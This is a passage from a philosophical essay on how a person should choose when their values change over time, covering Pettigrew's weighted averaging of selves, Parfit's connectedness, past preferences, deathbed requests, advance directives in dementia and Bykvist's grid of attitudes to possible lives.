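- Σₛ means that we add the results for all the possible states.

For each way their life might go, the person averages how much their selves in that life value it. They then weight these averages by how likely each life is, and choose the action with the highest total. A self's preferences don't count when evaluating a life in which that self never exists. For example, the value of Aneri's life as a conservation officer doesn't depend on what she would have thought of it if she had become a police officer.

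### Aneri's decision

Suppose police work scores 3 and conservation scores 6 by Aneri's present values. If she joins the police, her values will change, and police work will score 7 by her new values. If she chooses conservation, her values will not change. We can leave out her past self for now and give her present self weight *w* and her future self weight 1 − *w*.

Police work then scores 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w, and conservation scores 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6, so she should join the police only if *w* is below 0.25.

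| Weight on present self | Police work | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |

The police officer would be only 1 point better off than the conservation officer, but by the applicant's present values police work is 3 points worse. Joining the police is therefore justified only if the future self has more than three times the present self's weight. The weights in the first row of the table lead to the same choice as the Unchanging Utility Solution, and the last row gives all the weight to the present self.

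How much weight the present self needs to change the decision depends heavily on the scores. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri scores police work 3 now and 10 later, and conservation 5 throughout. She should then join the police unless her present self has more than five sevenths of the weight.

Averaging also doesn't fully answer his complaint that the Unchanging Utility Solution makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. Suppose the job that would make Aneri want only to follow orders scores 1 by her present values and 10 by the values it would give her. If her present self has a weight of 0.3, this job scores 7.3, police work 5.8 and conservation 6. The average includes her present horror at the job, but this can be outweighed if her future self would be contented enough. To avoid this, she would have to give less weight to selves whose values are very unlike her present ones.

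Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Anne, who has always dreamed of starting a family but now wants to keep travelling. They give her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3. Past Anne gives a score of 2 to settling down with a child and 1 to travelling. Present Anne reverses these scores, and future Anne, as a mother, gives the same scores as past Anne. The weighted average is 1.4 for settling down and 1.6 for travelling. They then add a second possible future Anne, who would give settling down a 5, and split the future weight equally between the two, which raises the average for settling down to 1.85.

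This calculation is deliberately simplified, and it uses the mother's judgement of a life of travel that she never had. By Pettigrew's rule, the Anne who carried on travelling should judge that life. If that Anne kept her present values and gave travelling a 2, travelling would score 1.9 and again have the highest score.

### Putting the selves on one scale

Aneri's calculation makes sense only if the applicant's 3 and the officer's 7 are on the same scale, and each self's preferences over gambles cannot establish that.

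The simplest conversion is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst option 0 and best option 1. The applicant gives police work 0 and conservation 1, while the police officer gives police work 1. Police work therefore scores 1 − *w* and conservation scores 1, so conservation wins for every positive *w*. Nothing about Aneri has changed, but the rule treats the applicant's favourite job as exactly as good for the applicant as the officer's favourite job is for the officer, so the scores no longer reflect the better fit that police work offered.

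Pettigrew rejects the rule for another reason. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of worse things that could happen to him. Each new horror becomes the worst outcome and gets 0, which raises the score of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. But Michael doesn't value ice cream more just because he has imagined something worse. Armstrong's scale has a similar weakness.

Another approach, which the economist John Harsanyi used to compare people, is to ask someone to imagine being each of them. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) illustrates this with Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena may also have an extended preference, like those Voorhoeve describes, between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. If she can also compare gambles over these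 combinations, we can derive utilities for both people on one scale from her preferences.

Greaves and Lederman defend the idea that people can have such extended preferences, but doubt that these preferences can rescue the theory that well-being consists in satisfying one's preferences. They argue that any version of the theory that uses extended preferences has at least one serious fault. The theory may fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons between people unsettled, or require an unattractive, holistic account of how preferences determine what is better.

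Their argument concerns the well-being of different people, so it does not directly rule out comparisons between Aneri's selves. But they also reject Harsanyi's claim that fully informed, rational people would all have the same extended preferences. Selves can differ in these preferences too, as Voorhoeve's artist and banker do. If the applicant and the officer disagree in this way, we must decide whose extended preferences to use before averaging. Pettigrew raises the more practical worry that people facing a change as big as parenthood may be unable to imagine their future selves well enough to make the comparison.

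The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed in 2006 that we could put rival moral theories on one scale by finding outcomes that have the same value under each theory. Two such outcomes would be enough, just as the freezing and boiling points of water are enough to define the Celsius scale. Aneri might try this with chocolate and lemon ice cream, since police training will surely not affect how much she likes either.

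But utilities apply to whole outcomes, which include her job. Once she is an officer, she will value eating chocolate ice cream as an officer more than she does now. Leaving the job out of the description doesn't help, because she will know she is in the police, and any outcome she considers likely will include a job she has come to value. The difference in utility between chocolate and lemon stays the same, so we can use it to match the units of the two scales, but not their zero points.

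In a group with fixed members, we wouldn't need the zero point, because adding 2 to all of one member's utilities raises every option's score by the same amount. But Aneri's police self exists only if she joins the police, so adding 2 to that self's utilities raises its utility for police work from 7 to 9 and leaves conservation's score at 6. Police work would then score 9 − 6w and would win whenever *w* was below 0.5.

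Pettigrew himself proposes matching intervals. Aneri compares the change in how much she values one outcome with the gap between two outcomes on her present scale. Suppose she now scores police work at 3 and a job in wildlife research at 7. If the value she places on police work will rise by exactly that gap, its new score will be 7. A second comparison of this kind, about a different outcome, fixes the whole new scale, and she never has to say how strong any desire is in absolute terms.

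This is probably the best of the proposals, but it requires very accurate judgements. If police work would really rise by only 3 points, it would score 6 − 3w and could not beat conservation at any positive weight. The officer might be able to look back and judge the change, but the applicant has to decide before it happens. Pettigrew expects people to understand their past selves better than they understand others. Strohmaier and Messerli are less confident, because people misremember how much they valued things, and remember even less well what those things were like. A mother may remember that childbirth hurt but not how the pain felt.

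### Why an average

Even if the selves' utilities are on a common scale, we could combine them in ways other than a weighted average, such as taking the median or the lowest. Pettigrew argues for weighted averages from what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, that the combined utilities should be no further from the selves' own utilities than necessary.

Suppose three selves score an evening at the cinema 3, 8 and 6, and an evening of darts 6, 9 and 3. Someone proposes combined scores of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts. This can't be right, because 6 and 4 would be closer to every self's scores. If we plot the selves as three points on a graph, the weighted averages fill the triangle between them. From any point outside the triangle, we can move closer to all three corners at once, but from a point inside it or on its edge, moving closer to one corner always takes us further from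 another. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a general version of this result that covers any number of selves and outcomes.

The proof assumes that we measure distance in a straight line, by squaring the differences between the scores, adding them and taking the square root. Pettigrew derives this measure, or one that orders distances in the same way, from five conditions. One is that outcomes on which two selves agree add nothing to the distance between them. Another is that two selves are further apart if they rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

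Weighted averages also avoid Arrow's problem, because they use more information than rankings contain. If every self gives one outcome a higher utility than another, that outcome also has the higher average. No self is a dictator as long as none has all the weight. If we set the weights in advance, the combined utility of an outcome depends only on the utilities the selves give to that outcome. Pettigrew adds that we already average utilities when we are uncertain, since an expected utility is a weighted average.

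But closeness may not be what a person should care about most. Suppose one self gives three jobs utilities of 0, 4 and 10, and a later self gives them 10, 4 and 0. With equal weights, the jobs average 5, 4 and 5, so the middle job comes last. If we instead score each job by the lower of its two utilities, the jobs get 0, 4 and 0, and the middle job comes first. The averages are closer to both selves' utilities, so the principle supports averaging. But someone who wanted above all never to be miserable could reasonably take the middle job. Armstrong similarly uses a minimum for identity preferences.

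The argument also does not determine the weights. A weighted average can give the present self a weight of 1 and every other self 0, and even then no alternative is closer to all the selves. Strohmaier and Messerli report that Isaacs defends almost exactly this view, on which people should maximise expected utility using their current beliefs and utilities. Pettigrew therefore needs his argument about unfairness, or something like it, to show that the other selves should have any weight.

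### Results that change with the date or the description

A weighted average can favor different options at different times even if the person's life goes as they expected. Suppose Fernando now assigns a utility of 10 to the charity scheme and 4 to keeping the money for his children. When he retires, he will assign them utilities of 4 and 9. At each date, he gives a weight of 0.6 to the self who is deciding and 0.4 to the other self. The average then favors the charity scheme now, by 7.6 to 6, and keeping the money for his children when he retires, by 7 to 6.4.

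| When he decides | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| At retirement | 6.4 | 7.0 |

Under the weighted average, Fernando should sign up today but want his money back at retirement, even though he has learned nothing new in between. The answer changes only because a different self then gets the larger weight. Fernando can foresee this, so the average gives him the same reason to join a scheme he can never leave as his present preferences did.

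Equal weights would remove the reversal, since charity would score 7 and his children 6.5 on both dates. Any other weights that did not depend on which self was deciding would also remove it. But with equal weights, Fernando at seventy would have to give his money to charity because of values he no longer held. Anyone building a utility function to serve a person for life has to choose between letting the function change as the person gets older and giving the person's present values no special importance.

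Matthias Hild showed a second kind of instability in 2001. Averaging beliefs and utilities separately can give opposite answers depending on how finely we describe what might happen. If we list only "seeing *Washington*" as an outcome, Maura and Noni each give it 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. If we list the biopic and the drama separately, each film averages −1 and they should stay at home. Hild constructed a case where the answer switches back and forth forever as the description becomes more detailed.

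Pettigrew replies that we should describe outcomes just finely enough to include everything that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. Further detail changes nobody's utilities. This rule is sensible, and it gives the right description of the film. But it requires a person to list the concerns of people they might become, and they may leave something out, as Worley feared we would when listing the conditions on a person's preferences.

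### One agent or a committee

An objection in the spirit of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard is that a person's past, present and future selves are unlike the members of a committee, who can act separately, argue with one another and resign. A person has one body and one life to lead, and most of what they do takes time. Chinara can only begin a novel today, relying on her later selves to continue it. If she thinks of those selves as other committee members with their own votes, her plan to write the book becomes a proposal that they may reject. But someone who has decided to write a novel ordinarily thinks she has settled what she will do.

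Fernando might object in the same way. When he resolves to give to charity regardless of what he later wants, he is trying to decide the question for his whole life. The average counts this resolution as one self's strong preference and weighs it against an opposing preference. It doesn't distinguish between a resolution and a mere wish of the same strength.

Pettigrew can answer part of this. His formula assumes only that people's values change over time, and a single agent's values can change. Aneri can't choose between the jobs on the grounds that she is a single agent, since she would be the same agent in either. She could adopt the weights as her own policy for taking her whole life seriously, without thinking of her selves as separate people. If resolutions matter to her, she could count keeping them as part of the value of an outcome.

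The objection does more damage to Pettigrew's reason for giving other selves any weight. He argues that members of a group could complain if someone decided for them using only his own values. It is much less clear that Aneri's future self could complain about Aneri in this way. Someone who endures dull training may later enjoy the career it leads to, while people who take on hardship for a committee may get nothing in return. Strohmaier and Messerli note that Bykvist has also questioned whether Pettigrew's picture of persons justifies treating one person's decision as a group choice. Without the comparison to a group, the average is still a coherent way to choose, but Pettigrew needs another reason why Aneri should count values she no longer has or does not yet have.

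## How much weight past and future preferences deserve

Almost everyone thinks people should take some account of what they will want in old age, but far fewer think they should take account of what they wanted as children. A weighted average can treat past and future selves alike, so anyone who uses one has to decide whether this difference is justified.

### Ambitions a person has dropped

Parfit imagines a man who, when he was young, wanted to write poems even if he later lost the desire to. The man no longer wants to write, and Parfit asks whether his old desire gives him any reason to write poems now. R. M. Hare asks a similar question about himself. He wanted to drive trains as a small boy, and he imagines being offered a job as an engine driver just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. Few of us would say he should give his childhood wish any weight.

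Richard Brandt concluded from cases like these that we ignore our own past desires when we decide what to do for ourselves. In his best-known example, a six-year-old decides he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he has lost interest by the time he is fifty, it would be absurd to make him go. Brandt used this against the theory that welfare consists in satisfying one's desires over a lifetime, since that theory gives no obvious reason to leave out the desires of a six-year-old.

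But the roller coaster is an easy case. The boy presumably wanted the ride because he expected to enjoy it, so his wish was persistence-conditional, and he knew very little about being fifty. Neither point applies to the poet, who still had his ambition at twenty-four. If he has no reason to write now, this may be because he can no longer fulfil that ambition. He wanted to be a poet who cared about poetry, and writing verses that bore him would not make him one. Fernando's case is different, because his money will do strangers as much good whether or not he still cares about them.

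We may also dismiss past desires because we care less about the past in general. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty, 2015) discusses a case of Parfit's in which you wake up in hospital with amnesia. A nurse tells you that you either had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people hope they have already had the longer one, although it involves more pain.

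This attitude seems natural, but it makes people reverse their own judgements. Dougherty imagines Victoria, who cares a fifth as much about past pleasures and pains as about future ones. On Friday she must choose between an hour of sunbathing and an hour of mowing the lawn the next day. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, the pleasure of sunbathing 10, and the discomfort of mowing −10. Sunbathing therefore scores 10 and mowing 5, so she sunbathes. Once the hour is over, she divides its pleasure or pain by five but still values the lawn in full. Mowing would now score 13 and sunbathing 2, so she regrets her choice, although she has learned nothing new. Dougherty thinks this is irrational.

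Even if it is reasonable to care less about past pleasures and pains than about future ones, that does not justify ignoring the poet's ambition. David Brink points out that people do not discount everything in their past this way. For example, someone might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past. If we care about past disgraces and achievements, we need some other reason to ignore past desires about them.

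Bykvist (2003), in *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences*, takes a less sweeping view than Brandt. As Viganò (2023) explains in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Bykvist thinks a past preference about the present counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. The past desires of Hare's boy and the poet therefore don't count, as expected, because neither man still has them. But a past preference might settle a close decision. If someone now wants equally to paint and to teach, and has wanted to paint for thirty years, those years could count in favour of painting.

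### Debts to earlier selves

Pettigrew argues that we sometimes have to give weight even to values we have abandoned. He begins with the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours in hard jobs to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go. If she went because of her grandmother's wishes, few people would say she had decided for a bad reason.

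Blandine is in a similar position toward her own past. For years she wanted to express emotions through music. She gave up time with friends to practise, and she studied hard at school so that she could support herself if music did not pay. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and now she wants above all to study particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics, which she has only because of work done by past selves who wanted something else.

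Pettigrew proposes that someone who has justly benefited from another's sacrifice must give some weight to the other's preferences, and that this also holds between one person's selves at different times. The minimum weight rises with the size of the sacrifice. The obligation is stronger if the beneficiary sought the benefit than if they could not refuse it. Blandine could hardly refuse her own education, so her obligation is fairly weak, but Pettigrew thinks she has one.

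Robert Nozick objects to principles of this kind because nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment for them. Pettigrew replies that there can be obligations that nobody is entitled to enforce. He also argues that someone doesn't make a sacrifice if they expect repayment, or would be repaid if their plan succeeded. This prevents people from creating debts by doing unwanted favours, because such favours are investments rather than sacrifices.

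This definition also seems to exclude most dropped ambitions. If Blandine practised in order to become a musician, a later career in music would have been what she gained from practising, so she made no sacrifice in Pettigrew's sense. Pettigrew accepts the same point about Roshni's grandmother, who made no sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that Roshni would go to university. He therefore supposes that Blandine's earlier selves worked to give her a good choice of careers. But then she fulfils their aim by choosing freely, and it is less clear why she should also favour music. The argument is strongest when an earlier self gave something up for the later one's benefit and separately cared about something else.

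It is also doubtful that people owe a value they have abandoned the respect they would owe a dead relative. Roshni's grandmother, unlike Blandine, never changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves did not change their minds either, since each kept its values for as long as it existed. This reply depends on the disputed comparison between a person and a group.

### Deathbed requests

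Brandt discusses a case that is harder for his view to handle, and he credits it to Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only his present and future preferences count, he should call one, but many people feel that this would betray the life he has led.

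Brandt suggests ignoring Bill's new desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew points out that this leaves Bill with no desires to guide his decision, because Brandt has already excluded his past ones. Pettigrew thinks a better explanation is that Bill's values have not changed. Bill still values integrity more than comfort, but fear is interfering with his ability to act on his values, as a craving might. Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who is overwhelmed by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to Rome, returns to it every day, and comes to believe in God. On her way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Most of us would think it acceptable to call one.

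Bricker describes a writer who has spent his life trying to produce a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. He finishes it, falls fatally ill, and decides, calmly and without fear, that he no longer cares about fame and would rather not publish. Bricker thinks the writer's earlier and later preferences really do conflict, because the young writer, if asked, would have refused to leave the decision to his altered later self. On Bricker's account, a prudent person takes a view of their life that does not depend on the date, so the earlier preferences still count.

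He averages the utilities that a person assigns to a whole life at each moment from birth to death, because adding them up would favor a longer life just for containing more moments. Suppose a man with incurable cancer has always thought that a final year of decline would make his life worse. At every moment he assigns 101 to a life of 50 years and 100 to one of 51 years that includes the decline. If we count one set of utilities per year, the totals are 5,050 and 5,100, so the longer life ranks higher although he never preferred it. The averages are 101 and 100, so the shorter life ranks higher, as he always preferred.

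But averaging over time gives a lot of weight to how long a preference lasts. The writer's change of heart takes up only the last moments of his life, so the average will almost certainly favour publishing. Brenda's faith is only days old, so the average may also weigh against her seeing a priest, even though her conversion was sincere. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* treats how much a preference's duration matters as a separate question from how to compare the strengths of different preferences. Brenda's case suggests that a preference's weight should not be simply proportional to its duration, since someone who has changed their mind after real reflection should not have to wait decades for the new view to matter.

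### Caring less about distant selves

The case for counting future preferences is that the present self makes decisions that later selves cannot make but will have to live with. This case doesn't depend on debts. Pettigrew imagines a similar situation in a group where only one member at a time can make decisions, and the role passes from one member to the next. He thinks each decision-maker would have to consider the others simply because they cannot decide for themselves.

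Hare's account of prudence in *Moral Thinking* (1981) gives future preferences great authority. He distinguishes what a person wants now for now, what they want now for later, and what they will want later for then. In his account of prudence, as in the Unchanging Utility Solution, only what a person wants at each time for that time counts, so Fernando's present preference about his pension does not.

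Parfit thinks we can reasonably care less about some of our future selves. A person shares many memories, beliefs and intentions with their self next week, and far fewer with their self in forty years. Parfit calls these links psychological connectedness, and argues that they often matter more than being the same person. On his view, someone can rationally care less about a future pain because they are only weakly connected to the self who will feel it, but not merely because it is further away in time.

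This is different from discounting the future because one might die. Pettigrew considers someone who prefers one block of chocolate today to two in a week. If they value each block equally and the risk of death is their only reason for this preference, they must think they have at least an even chance of dying within the week.

People should not mistreat their distant future selves, even if they care less about them. Parfit suggests that if we stop regarding great imprudence as irrational, we should regard it as morally wrong, because it is wrong to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. A young smoker who feels no connection with his older self dying of lung disease has less self-interested reason to protect him, but more reason to see him as another person he is harming.

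### Whether changing preferences can be exploited

In 2018 the philosopher Arif Ahmed objected that discounting by connectedness leaves people open to exploitation. Connectedness does not fade at a constant rate. Within an hour I will have forgotten most of what is passing through my mind now, so I am much less connected to myself in an hour than to myself in a minute. But I am almost as connected to myself in a year and an hour as to myself in a year and a minute, because by then only long-lasting memories and traits will remain.

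I might therefore prefer one block of chocolate in a minute to two in an hour, but prefer two blocks in a year and an hour to one in a year and a minute. After a year, I will prefer the single block in the second choice too. A trader could charge me a little to arrange the larger, later reward and then charge me again to switch back, leaving me with the single block I could have had for free.

Ahmed assumes that the way a person discounts the next day, or the next year, should not depend on today's date. Pettigrew rejects this assumption because someone may be more closely connected to the next day's self on the day their first child is born than on an ordinary day, since they will remember more of that day. But he admits that the problem remains for people whose days are all much alike.

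His more important reply is that being exploitable does not make someone irrational. In his example, I prefer a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon, so a friend could charge me a small fee to swap tickets each time. It would be irrational to choose paying both fees over having the *In the Heights* ticket for free. But I may never meet anyone who makes these two offers, and having preferences that change is different from accepting the offers.

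Pettigrew also argues that no other preferences would serve me better in every situation. If I had preferred *In the Heights* all day, I would have avoided the two payments. But if the friend had offered me one final choice in the morning, with those preferences I would have taken the ticket my actual morning self likes less. I cannot add up the gains and losses neutrally, because the two selves disagree about what counts as a gain.

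This seems right as a defence of people who change their minds, but it is less reassuring to someone who can foresee both offers. If Fernando's pension scheme allowed members to leave for a fee, he might pay to join it now and pay again to leave when he retired. His children would then get what they would have got if he had done nothing, minus both fees. A scheme he could never leave would prevent the second payment, but only by denying him what he wants after he retires.

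### Fernando and the Russian nobleman

As before, Fernando now assigns a value of 10 to the charity scheme and 4 to keeping the money for his children, and will assign them 4 and 9 after he retires. In this example, he has had his present values for twenty years, will keep them for ten more, and will then live for twenty years with his new ones. The table shows what each view implies today, and what it implies at retirement if he can then take the money back.

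| What counts | Today: charity against children | At retirement: charity against children |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferences he has when deciding | 10 against 4: sign | 4 against 9: take it back |
| What he wants at each time for that time | 4 against 9: don't sign | 4 against 9: take it back |
| The average over his whole adult life | 7.6 against 6: sign | 7.6 against 6: leave it |
| The average over present and future years | 6 against 7.3: don't sign | 4 against 9: take it back |
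| Both selves, with half weight for the other one | 8 against 5.7: sign | 6 against 7.3: take it back |

The second row follows Hare, since the money will be spent only after Fernando retires. The third follows Bricker and leaves out Fernando's childhood. The fourth follows a version of prudence that Bricker mentions but does not adopt, on which past preferences are irrelevant. It therefore excludes Fernando's twenty years of concern for strangers, and this alone reverses the answer. The last row treats the two selves as half connected, in the spirit of Parfit.

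On Brandt's and Bykvist's views of past preferences, the retired Fernando has no reason to honour his earlier wish. Pettigrew's argument from sacrifice might give him one, since his younger self went without things to save for his retirement. But with these scores, leaving the money with the charities scores higher overall only if the younger self gets more than five elevenths of the weight, so a debt that required only "some weight" would not be enough.

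Viganò offers a rule that does not require scores. She argues that we must not destroy the conditions, such as health, education and an adequate income, that a later self would need to pursue any set of principles. A young athlete, for example, may devote herself to sport but should get enough education to change careers. Fernando could therefore sign away a tenth of his pension if he could live on the rest, but perhaps not half. Viganò also holds that a later self whose core principles have changed may abandon an earlier self's plans, so she would presumably be uneasy about a scheme that people cannot leave.

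Parfit's Russian nobleman makes a similar decision with much more at stake. He is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

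In middle age he does ask her. If she accepts his earlier description of himself, she may believe that she made her promise to someone who is no longer there to release her from it. Weak connectedness then reduces the older man's authority over the promise, but it also makes it unclear what right the young man had to decide what happened to an inheritance that would come to somebody else. The wife can avoid this problem by treating the two men as one person who was entitled to bind himself, but she would then have to explain why the same person cannot now release her.

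The nobleman's case therefore depends on the promise as well as on the weights given to his preferences. Fernando has made no promise when he decides whether to sign. If he signs, his trustee will be in much the same position as the nobleman's wife.

### Averaging different degrees of patience

A person's patience also changes over time. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each period of delay. Someone with a constant discount factor never reverses a preference just because two rewards draw nearer. But if we average two utility functions with different constant discount factors, the combined function's discount factor is not constant.

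Suppose a person's impatient side has a discount factor of 0.5 and their patient side has one of 0.9, and we give the two equal weight.

| Periods away | Impatient | Patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

A reward of 10 now beats a reward of 13.5 in the next period, because the second is worth only 0.7 × 13.5 = 9.45. But if we delay both by one period, the smaller reward is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the larger one 0.53 × 13.5 = 7.155. The average then favours waiting, although each side alone would make the same choice in both cases. This happens because the impatient side gives almost no weight to distant rewards, so the patient side increasingly determines the average as the delay grows.

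In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that any weighted average of the utilities of people with different discount factors has this bias towards the present, if they value each period's rewards in the same way. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward *t* periods away counts 1/(1 + *t*) as much as an immediate one, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. They also prove that when people's discount factors all differ, every rule that is consistent over time and respects unanimous preferences follows the preferences of one person.

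These results concern several decision-makers who evaluate the same stream of rewards together. Jackson and Yariv suggest that the decision-makers could also be different motives within one person, which they distinguish from a conflict between present and future selves. To apply the results to successive selves, we have to put the selves' utilities on one scale. We also have to assume that each self evaluates the whole stream, including periods when it does not exist, and discounts it from a common starting date. But a seventy-year-old may not discount rewards received at thirty as if they were still to come.

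Jackson and Yariv call preferences consistent only if the ranking of two streams stays the same when both are delayed, but whether a person will go back on a plan depends on how we update the average. If we reset the weights to be equal each period, the person will plan to wait for the 13.5 and then take the 10 when it becomes available. If we keep discounting from the original date, the comparison remains 7 against 7.155 and the person will wait, but we are then judging today's choice by weights fixed in the past.

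### Advance directives and dementia

Dementia can make a person's present interests differ more from their earlier wishes than retirement does. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She read mysteries without keeping her place, painted much the same picture repeatedly, and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that, before her illness, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening disease she got after developing dementia. If she now gets pneumonia, her doctors have to decide whether to treat her.

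Dworkin argues that they should follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, in living a life that is good by one's own standards. Margo still has an experiential interest in being alive. But she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her last competent view still determines her critical interests. Dworkin thinks we respect people's autonomy so that they can live by their own values, including by deciding how their lives should end.

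In a 1995 reply to Dworkin, Rebecca Dresser argues that many people do not live by an overall plan of the kind he describes. People may also sign directives without understanding what dementia will be like, and may expect a misery that someone like Margo does not feel. Once Margo has lost her competence, she cannot correct this mistake by changing her directive. Dresser thinks the state may protect Margo's present interest in continuing a life she enjoys.

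Parfit's view of connectedness seems to support Dresser. If Margo shares few memories and values with the woman who signed the directive, that woman's wishes look more like instructions about someone else. Weak connectedness also makes it harder to say that the signer was protecting her own future, which was part of why the decision seemed so clearly hers. Averaging Margo's preferences over her lifetime would favour the directive if she had held her earlier view for decades. Her present preferences are hard to include in the calculation, because she may have no opinion about her survival, only pleasures that depend on it.

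This makes Margo unlike Fernando, who will be able to compare his old values with his new ones and give reasons for the change. She has not reconsidered her earlier wish and is no longer able to. One could therefore say that the wish remains her considered judgement, just as a sleeping person still has political opinions. This argument is weaker if people with dementia can form new values. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many of them can still value things, and may care about being useful or doing something well, even when they cannot see their lives as a whole. Paul Menzel and Bonnie Steinbock proposed in 2013 that a directive should gain force as the patient's ability to enjoy life declines. On their view, Margo's directive has less force now, while she is contented, than it would in the last stages of her illness.

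The law gives earlier refusals considerable authority. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal that covers the treatment binds doctors as a present refusal would. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. A person needs mental capacity to withdraw a refusal formally. But the refusal also becomes invalid if they do anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision, and the Act does not say that they must have capacity when they do this. Many American states let patients revoke a directive whatever their mental condition. Under either rule, it is not obvious whether Margo's enjoyment of her sandwiches would cancel an earlier refusal.

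Requests to die are more restricted. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor may act on a person's earlier written request for euthanasia when advanced dementia has left them unable to confirm it. Quebec began to allow advance requests for medical assistance in dying in October 2024. But both systems require the patient to be suffering unbearably when the doctor acts, so a contented Margo would not qualify, whatever she had written.

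## Choices that decide which preferences a person will have

Fernando will have both sets of preferences, one after the other, whether or not he signs. Someone choosing between two lives may only ever have one set, so the choice also determines which preferences there will be to judge the chosen life by. If Bykvist's philosopher takes the teaching job in Oxford, the folk fiddler in Sweden will never exist. We then can't weigh the fiddler's preferences by how long they last, and the philosopher can't owe the fiddler anything for past sacrifices. But if the philosopher moves to Sweden, he or she will have the fiddler's preferences instead of the Oxford professor's.

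In the career case, the philosopher will prefer whichever life they take up. Bykvist contrasts this with a person considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own falls short, and prefer to be single. If she stays single, her standards will be less demanding and she will prefer to be married. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden would call the career decision self-reinforcing and the marriage decision self-frustrating.

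The problem remains even if a good life must be objectively worthwhile as well as welcome to the person who leads it. Bykvist points out that if marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, the person's preference may have to break the tie, and we still don't know which preference to use.

### A grid of attitudes

Bykvist puts a person's attitudes to her possible lives in a grid. Each row gives the attitudes she would have while leading one of those lives. A positive number means she favours a life, for example by being glad of it or seeing it in a good light. A negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral.

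| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Career case, leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Career case, leading life 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage case, leading life 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Marriage case, leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Third case, leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Third case, leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The attitudes concern each life as a whole, and the lives are equally long. Bykvist also assumes that all the preferences in the grid are coherent, autonomous and about the person's own life, so we can't settle a conflict between them by disqualifying some of them.

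The third case leads to a contradiction if we accept two plausible principles. Bykvist calls one of them World-Bound Well-Being: a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. He calls the other Dominance: if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the preferred life is better for her. The argument runs as follows:

1. While leading life 1 she is neutral about it, so by World-Bound Well-Being it is not good for her.
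2. While leading life 2 she rates it at 6, so it is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so life 1 is not better than life 2.
4. But she prefers life 1 while leading life 1, by 0 to −2, and also while leading life 2, by 8 to 6.
5. By Dominance, life 1 is therefore better for her than life 2, which contradicts step 3.

The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether each is above zero, so the two rows don't need to be on the same scale.

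We can imagine someone having her attitudes, though they may look strange. Suppose life 1 is staying in a dictatorship as a dissident and life 2 is emigrating. If she stays, she will be too exhausted to feel glad about her life, though she will think leaving would have been worse. If she emigrates, she will be happy, but she will still think staying would have been the finer life.

### Judging each life by the person who leads it

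Bykvist gives up Dominance. He compares two lives by how much the person would favour each one while leading it. These ratings lie on the diagonal of the grid. In the third case they are 0 for life 1 and 6 for life 2, so life 2 is better. Life 2 is also better in the career case, by 8 to 0. In the marriage case it is better by 6 to −2, although while leading it she would wish she had led life 1.

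He argues that Dominance gives too little weight to how the person feels about the life she actually has. Suppose she would rate both lives at −20 while leading life 1 and at 20 while leading life 2. She would detest life 1 and love life 2, but anyone who considers only comparisons has to call them equally good, because she is indifferent between them whichever one she leads.

Dominance can also rank lives in a circle. Suppose a person could lead any of three lives and would rank them like this:

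| While leading | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1 | Life 3 | Life 1 | Life 2 |
| Life 2 | Life 1 | Life 2 | Life 3 |
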